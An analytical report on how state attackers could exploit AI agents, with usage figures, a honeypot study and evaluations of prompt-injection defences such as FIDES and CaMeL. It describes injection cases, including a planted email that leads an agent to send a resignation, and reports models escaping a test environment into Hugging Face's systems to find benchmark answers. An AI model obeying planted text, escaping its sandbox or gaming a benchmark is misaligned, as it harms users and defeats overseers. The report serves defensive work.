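| Deployment | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Way out or power to act | What a state would want | Limits that change the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
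| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Public bug reports, libraries, web pages | Source code, keys, access tokens | Runs commands, uses the network, changes code | A way into production systems, or into software that others install | An isolated environment without production keys, and a second person's review of changes |
| Office assistant that reads company mail | Any email or shared file from outside | Whatever the employee can open | Sometimes only links and images in its answers | Correspondence, plans and contacts over a long period | Narrower search permissions, and no automatic links or messages to outside addresses |
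| Customer-service agent tied to back-end systems | Every customer's message | Customer records and account functions | Replies to strangers, changes accounts | Records that show where particular people live, travel or whom they call | A check by the back-end system, on each request, that the record belongs to the person asking |
| Personal agent connected to private accounts | Email, invitations, websites | Mail, calendar, files, sometimes a bank account | Sends messages, makes purchases, signs in to websites | Private correspondence, movements, and a way into an employer | Fewer connected accounts, and approval before it sends or signs in to anything |

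A developer's coding agent is the most valuable of the four to an intruder if it can reach production systems, because the intruder could then go from reading one company's code to changing what its customers run. In the Binance theft, the intruders found a token on one engineer's computer that could be used to deploy programs on the company's systems. Meta suggests keeping untrusted input (A) away from a coding agent by filtering everything it reads by author. That may work for a company's internal code, but most software depends on libraries written by strangers. Most developers would find it more practical to limit the agent's access to sensitive systems (B) by keeping production keys off the machine where it works.

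Human approval of each agent action is becoming less common. Willison noted that by September 2026 Anthropic had made "auto mode", which approves actions automatically, the default in Claude Code for three of its subscription plans. Auto mode saves developers many interruptions, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day probably don't read them all, but it makes isolating the agent more important.

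Restricting an office assistant to messages from trusted senders protects less against a state than against a criminal, because a state group may already control the mailbox of a partner or supplier. Limiting the assistant's permissions is a better place to start, because an assistant that can search only the documents for an employee's current projects has less to leak than one that can search everything the employee was ever allowed to open. Only 43 percent of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026). The figure comes from Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365.

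A customer-service agent has to read untrusted content because its job is to answer strangers, so the limit has to be on what it can retrieve. If the back-end system releases only the logged-in customer's record, an attacker whose injection succeeds gets only their own record. If the agent decides whose record to fetch, the attacker may get anyone's. States want such records. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that Chinese state hackers had stolen customers' call records from several telecommunications companies, although no AI agent was involved.

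A personal agent is the hardest to limit, because people buy it to work across their accounts. Access to a mailbox can also give an attacker access to other accounts, since many services send password reset links by email. When OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended using logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts and keeping logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Following this advice would greatly reduce users' exposure, but Willison considers it unfair to leave such decisions to them, and few are likely to think about which mode to use before each task.

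### How many people and organisations use agents

Personal agents became mass products in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched Dots, its proactive assistants, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20 and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Depending on what the user connects, a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases. It can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A related feature for paying within ChatGPT prompts the user for approval.

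OpenAI has not published how many people use Dots. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business users, which is roughly the number who could try one. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so staff there may have a personal assistant at work without their employer having made a separate decision about it.

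There are better figures for Muse, Meta's personal agent. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put daily use at about 25 percent of those who had set it up, or some 2.5 million people. The Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) lists connecting email and calendars among the popular uses and notes that Muse reaches bank accounts through a payment service.

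Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails, holds private data and buys things has all three properties and should not act without supervision. Whether Muse complies depends on when it stops to ask its user for approval. Meta had already conceded in 2025 that some popular uses would not fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive.

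Companies adopted agents earlier. Md Nur reports in *Enterprise AI agent boom draws attention of state-sponsored hackers* that Microsoft found more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with low-code tools, which need little programming. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals covered by Help Net Security, 67 percent of organisations used agents to automate tasks, 52 percent to retrieve data and 50 percent to write code.

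Far fewer organisations know what their agents can reach. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 21 percent of organisations keep a real-time inventory of their agents and another 32 percent keep less current records. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what they could access or what they were allowed to do. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the most recent survey, in which 70 percent of organisations let AI make decisions that had needed human approval a year earlier, and 49 percent could see and audit everything an agent did.

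Okta and Illumio sell remedies for the problems they measured. Token Security sponsored the survey that found 82 percent of enterprises had unknown agents, and Cloud Security Alliance credits it with co-writing the questionnaire. Still, several surveys with different sponsors point the same way, and security chiefs have little reason to overstate their own ignorance. According to Md Nur, the security company Tenable examined cloud systems directly rather than surveying people, and found that 18 percent of organisations had given AI services administrative permissions that they rarely audited. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that employees can now build agents inside sales and project-tracking software, and that these often get past the usual controls because they run on the employee's own credentials. This explains some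 of the gap in oversight.

### Personal agents of officials and staff

A government can ban personal agents from its own systems, but it has little control over an official's private mailbox. States have long targeted such mailboxes. According to a US indictment of July 2018, Russian military intelligence officers used a phishing email to get into the personal account of the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and stole more than 50,000 emails.

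An intruder who can log in to an official's account with a stolen password doesn't need an agent. The agent matters more when the account is well protected, for example by a physical security key that makes a stolen password useless. A personal agent is already logged in with the official's permission, so an intruder can get around the key by feeding the agent misleading text. Careful officials could therefore lose some of their protection by connecting an agent. The agent's memory may also contain a summary of the official's travel, family and worries that a spy would otherwise have to compile from thousands of messages.

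Work material can reach the agent too. A busy aide might ask a personal agent to summarise a briefing paper or arrange a minister's trip, which would leave the details in a private account that no security team monitors. Md Nur cites a survey for Microsoft in which 29 percent of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. The respondents were data security professionals, so the figure may reflect their own habits or their impression of what colleagues do. No comparable figure seems to have been published for officials.

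Banning the agents might only make staff hide them. A ministry would probably do better to offer an approved agent with narrow permissions, and to ask the few people a state is most likely to study not to give personal agents access to their main private mailbox.

### Defence and critical infrastructure

Six agencies report in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent that supports a mission-critical capability seems unlikely to be doing only low-risk work unless its part is very minor, so the agencies evidently think some operators have gone further than they should.

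The guidance doesn't give the number of these agents or describe a real one, so outsiders can't tell how many are near weapons or physical equipment and how many sort invoices at a defence ministry. An agent on an isolated military network has no direct way to send data out, which removes one condition of the trifecta. But it may still read documents brought in from elsewhere and change things inside the network, so isolation protects secrets better than it prevents sabotage.

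Even an agent with no connection to pumps or switches could interest a state attacker. CISA's advisory on Volt Typhoon reports that the group took documents about industrial control systems and electrical switchgear, which would help anyone planning to disrupt that equipment. A maintenance assistant that can search a utility's manuals, fault reports and repair schedules would make the same kind of material easy for an intruder to find. A utility should probably treat that assistant as sensitive even if it can only read documents.

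### A honeypot study of exposed model servers

*OllamaDrama*, a September 2026 study by Elzer and colleagues, used decoys known as honeypots to examine what happens to AI systems that anyone can reach. The decoys imitated Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own servers. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices listed nearly 20,000 exposed copies.

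The team ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September. Two gave fixed answers, while the other two remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums. One of each kind ran in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt, and one of each kind ran on a university network.

Together they recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79 percent of the requests were only to find out what the server was or which models it had. Another 56,063 sent something to the model, very often a trivial sum or a word to repeat, probably to check that it worked. The remaining 3,983 were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. Automated programs sent most of the requests. The typical address made two or three requests, but one made 63,690.

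Some visitors went further and tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency, read stored cloud credentials, or get the model to use tools for reading and writing files. Some left messages asking the server's owner for a bitcoin "donation". One visitor tried to set up a chatbot with an invented personality that would recruit students to a supposed research institute.

Elzer and colleagues attribute none of this to a state. One series of attacks came from a Russian internet provider, but people anywhere can route traffic through Russia. The study found nobody using the decoys to attack third parties. It also found no indirect prompt injection, but that means little because the decoys did not read email or web pages. The decoys also had no documents worth stealing and no real model, which a careful visitor could have discovered by asking one difficult question. The study is good evidence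 that opportunists quickly find an unprotected model server, but it was very unlikely to detect a patient spy.

### Who is worth months of preparation?

An agent's exposure to any attacker depends mainly on whether strangers can reach it and what it can do, but its exposure to a state also depends on whose agent it is. Automated probes constantly hit a hobbyist's unprotected model server, but an intelligence service would have almost no interest in it. A negotiator's assistant that accepts mail only from known partners may go a year without an attack and then face one designed specifically for it.

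State groups have worked for months to reach people with particular kinds of access. TraderTraitor spent about two months on one employee of a company that made wallet software. If a state was behind the XZ Utils back door, it spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who ran the project. Officials, defence engineers and system administrators are obvious targets. So are exiles and journalists whom a government wants to silence. They often have the least protection, because they have no employer's security team, and they may use a personal agent that holds all their contacts.

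Preparation also takes less work than it used to. Md Nur describes Google's finding that an Iranian state group, APT42, gave a model biographical details of its targets to produce convincing personas, and that a North Korean group used one to map job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity firms. If research that took a person a week now takes an afternoon, a group can study people who were previously not important enough to justify the time. Testing an attack on an agent also takes less work per target than researching a person, because the same attack may work against everyone who uses the product.

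Most users, however, face criminals rather than states. Criminals were behind most of the known attacks on agents and their suppliers in 2026, including the malicious skills on ClawHub. In the few cases that involved states or suspected state groups, the attackers went after cryptocurrency firms and a target in Ukraine. A state group that compromises a product with thousands of users may ignore nearly all of them. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, continued their attack against only about 0.6 percent of the organisations that downloaded the tainted update.

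That percentage can also support the opposite conclusion, because the other 99.4 percent had a state's back door in their networks and were safe only because the hackers weren't interested in them. Popular agents could likewise let a state choose targets from among their users. If one in 10,000 of the people who set up Muse in its first weeks had a job or a relative that interested a foreign government, that would be about 1,000 people, all using the same product.

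### Ordinary users as a route to someone else

An ordinary user can matter to a state because of whom they know. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the memory of Meta's Muse agent may hold information about users' friends, family and contacts who never agreed to use it. If an official refuses to use an agent, their spouse's agent may still hold information about them, such as the dates of a family holiday. If an attacker used that agent to message the official from the spouse's real account, the message would also be more convincing than one from a stranger.

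No state group is publicly known to have reached someone through a friend's or relative's agent, but states have used ordinary people's equipment in other ways. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers. The group used the routers to disguise where its traffic came from and had no apparent interest in the owners.

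Suppliers are probably the most exposed, because state groups reached victims through software they trusted in the SolarWinds and axios compromises. A person whose agent only orders groceries and who knows nobody of interest is probably less exposed. Many people fall between these two groups and would never think of themselves as targets, such as a bookkeeper at a firm that services a power company, or a volunteer who maintains a small library that a popular agent installs. A state might care more about who trusts these people than about the money or keys a criminal would want from their agents.

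## How much protection do present defences give?

Defenders can make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions, and they can limit what it can do if it follows them. In tests, limiting the agent's actions has worked much better than trying to make the model resist, but the limits also prevent the agent from doing some of the work its owner wants.

### What each defence relies on

Besides training the model and marking outside text, developers can filter out passages that look like instructions before the model reads them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a filter makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive both the filter and the model, but that neither training nor filtering guarantees protection. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt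 injection.

Other defences limit the damage an attacker can do when the model is fooled. An agent given only the access its task requires has fewer accounts to misuse, and an access token that expires when the task ends is little use to a thief afterwards. Software can block an agent from sending email or money once it has read text from an untrusted source. A person can also review each important action, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones.

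Defenders can also use logs and monitoring to detect attacks, and can undo the harm by restoring an earlier state. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an injection, so an agent's failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. A state group that practises using its own account would leave fewer such signs. It is hard to say how well monitoring works, because researchers' tests mostly count successful attacks and completed tasks, not how soon anyone would notice an attack.

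### An agent built from two models

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest design, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service agent of this kind might send a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Instructions hidden in outside data can't reach the model, but the agent can do very little.

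The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a named variable, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing its contents.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that extends this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

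1. The privileged model requests the emails, and the software stores their text under a name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise the stored text. The software stores the summary under a second name.
3. The privileged model tells the software to send whatever is under the second name to the colleague.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, only a quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything.

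FIDES also labels data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). When it combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

$$T \sqcup U = U.$$

A result is labelled untrusted ($U$) if any part of it is untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks the label on everything the privileged model had seen when it chose that action. If the label is $U$, the software blocks the action, however persuasive the text was. Similar labels keep confidential data from people who aren't entitled to it.

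Some tasks depend on what the text contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email asks for one. For these, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an instruction. A hostile email could still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but its sender could do that just by asking for one.

The guarantee covers the agent's choice of actions but not the accuracy of what it writes. Planted text can't change who receives the summary, but it can distort it, so a state group that wanted to mislead a minister rather than steal documents might still succeed. The guarantee also depends on the labels being right. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that such systems normally trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes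 in a stranger's text gives it a trusted label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks for the agent and 36 goals for an attacker, set in simulations of office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. With the model GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. A basic agent under the same kind of rules also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks in three of the four environments. The rules therefore provide the security, and the two-model design lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise prevent. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

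| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With FIDES, the agent completed about 50 percent of tasks on average, down from 84 percent without protection. That was still 8 percentage points more than the basic agent with rules, which is the comparison Costa and colleagues emphasise. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's result for travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent, and today's models are far stronger than either, so the loss has probably shrunk. But some of the loss doesn't depend on the model, because many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

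CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, takes the idea further by having the privileged model write a program for the whole task. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Costa and colleagues' test used the benchmark's own attacks, which were not designed to defeat FIDES. Many defences have done well on such tests and then failed against attackers who studied them first.

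In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had allowed attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, one that marks text for the model and one that repeats the user's request, had reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1 percent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

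This was deliberately a worst case. Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and the researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power. They also assumed access to the model's inner workings for some attacks. A state group could afford the computing power but would not normally have that access to a commercial model.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much more limited attacker, which learned only whether its attempts had succeeded and had six rounds to improve each attack. The defences included filters and systems that restrict what the agent can do. The table shows some of the paper's attack success rates, along with one result from Narisetty and colleagues.

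| Defence | Type | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Filter | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Limits actions | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

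With no defence, the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, so even PIGuard prevented nearly half of the attacks that would have succeeded. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that it needed. Progent, which checks each use of a tool against rules about what the task requires, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

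Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also lost more useful work than any other defence. These results are less encouraging than its developers' own figures, and suggest that buyers should measure how much useful work it loses on their own model and tasks. Ma and several of the same colleagues developed ROPE, another of the systems that did well, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

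Most of these models are small and cheap, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents. The fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time with no defence, so a vendor could report excellent results for almost any filter tested on that model.

The user's request also made a large difference. Agents were most vulnerable when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a website's to-do list. An agent told to take its tasks from a document has no obvious way to recognise a task that doesn't belong there. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2 percent of such cases, compared with 17.3 percent when the user had specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 percent for every type of request.

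Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with one small model and a single handwritten adaptive attack. They think systems that limit actions may be harder to defeat than filters, but argue that these systems have not yet faced the kind of independent testing that broke the other 12 defences. Ma and colleagues partly provide that testing, although their test was short, at six rounds.

OpenAI doesn't expect better training to stop prompt injection completely, which is a credible admission from a company that sells AI agents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In one test, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the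 attacks this attacker had found. Even so, it compared prompt injection to online scams and concluded that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

FIDES gets its guarantee by refusing some of the things a person can do on the web. OpenAI's browser agent is supposed to do almost all of them, so the zero in the FIDES test doesn't contradict OpenAI. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that agents built on current models can be both general-purpose and reliably safe. OpenAI also advised users to give specific instructions instead of asking an agent to read their email and take whatever action is needed. Ma and colleagues' results support that advice, but people buy personal agents largely so that they don't have to spell everything out.

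### The six-agency guidance

Governments have had to advise organisations before researchers settled these questions. The May 2026 guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate divides the risks of agents into five kinds:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an intruder steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** an organisation sets the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
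- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. If told to keep a server running as much as possible, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** faults or attacks spread among connected agents and tools. An agent may also pick a malicious tool because its description is persuasive.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

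Some of these failures can occur without an attacker and still make an attack easier. In the example, a state group could break into the server more easily, even if the group did not know the agent existed.

Many of the recommended controls treat the agent much like a new employee who isn't fully trusted. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and other systems should refuse any agent that isn't listed. Credentials should expire when a job is complete, and software should check that each request is permitted. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools and be unable to alter their logs. A person should approve any action that would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection,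 but only as one layer among several.

The guidance lists dozens of measures without ranking them or giving evidence of how well each works, so a small organisation may not know where to begin. The appendix is probably the best place to start, since it covers the ordinary security an organisation should have before deploying an agent, such as strong authentication, least privilege, supplier checks and a tested incident response plan.

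For now, the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. They suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of automated. But they recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, which is somewhat inconsistent with their advice to avoid such tasks.

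### The case for wider use

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice that was more favourable to agents. The advice followed a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a benchmark. The agency saw this as a warning about what agents can do, but also thought agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before expanding the agents' autonomy and privileges.

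In May, the agencies presented low-risk work as the limit for agents, while in July the Australian agency presented it as the starting point. The two positions overlap, because the May guidance also recommends gradual deployment and its restrictions are meant to last only until standards and testing mature. The July approach may be more practical, because many organisations already use agents for sensitive work and may be more likely to follow advice on expanding safely than advice to stop.

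Cyber defence is hard to count as low-risk work, though, because a security agent has to read attackers' files and messages and may see an organisation's most sensitive logs. If it can also disconnect computers or disable accounts, it has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining. It would be safer to start by having the agent sort alerts and recommend responses, while a person takes the action. The Australian Signals Directorate gives no figures for how much agents help defenders, so it is hard to say how much risk that help would justify.

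### Government standards

There are few precise requirements for agents because much of the government work on them is at an early stage. In the United States, most of this work takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) opened a consultation with companies and researchers on how to secure AI agents, with replies due by 9 March. In February, NIST began a programme of standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

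More detailed rules may come from NIST's control overlays. NIST has a general catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies have to follow, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST and CAISI had started developing overlays for agents and other AI systems. NIST proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

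None of this is a law on agents, but the law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's programme could influence what large buyers demand from suppliers and what regulators expect. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI systems, and David C based his advice on them.

### Which controls would have mattered?

Both Australian documents present AI-specific measures as an addition to ordinary security. The attributed cases can help test whether ordinary security matters more. The table lists controls that might have helped in the three cases involving a target's AI and in the axios compromise, where AI was incidental.

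| Case | Attribution | Ordinary controls | AI-specific controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | FBI, to North Korea | No outside code on work computers; narrow, short-lived deployment tokens; a second approval before the signing service authorises large transfers | Tighter limits on the internal AI tool, if its access was broad |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE campaign | Google, to a suspected North Korean group | Blocking unapproved programs | Checking coding agents' settings for changes |
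| UAC-0099 malware | ESET, to a Russia-aligned group | Blocking scripts from unknown sources | Sending an AI scanner's refusals to a person |
| axios compromise | Google and Microsoft, to North Korea | Waiting before installing new versions | None needed |

In each case, an ordinary control could have interrupted the attack. At Binance, the intruders found the deployment token on 20 October and deployed their container nine days later. If the token had expired after a day, they would have needed another, although they might have been able to get one from the same engineer's computer. The two tampered versions of axios were available for about three hours, so a company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them.

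Training a model to resist hostile text would probably not have helped against MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, because it altered the coding agent's settings directly. Checking those settings resembles the established security practice of comparing important files with approved copies. UAC-0099 is the only case that calls for a control made specifically for AI, and nobody has shown that the comment it planted fooled any AI system.

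Ordinary controls look better in hindsight than they are. Binance had security software and followed normal practice after the infection in June, but still lost billions of dollars. Few cases have been attributed, and those would not include an injection that nobody noticed.

Ordinary controls would also have done little to stop some attacks outside the record of attributed attacks. The February 2026 attack on an AI coding assistant's publishing system would probably have failed if the agent that read public comments had had no access to the publishing token. EchoLeak, the demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, similarly depended on Copilot being able to read both outside email and internal files.
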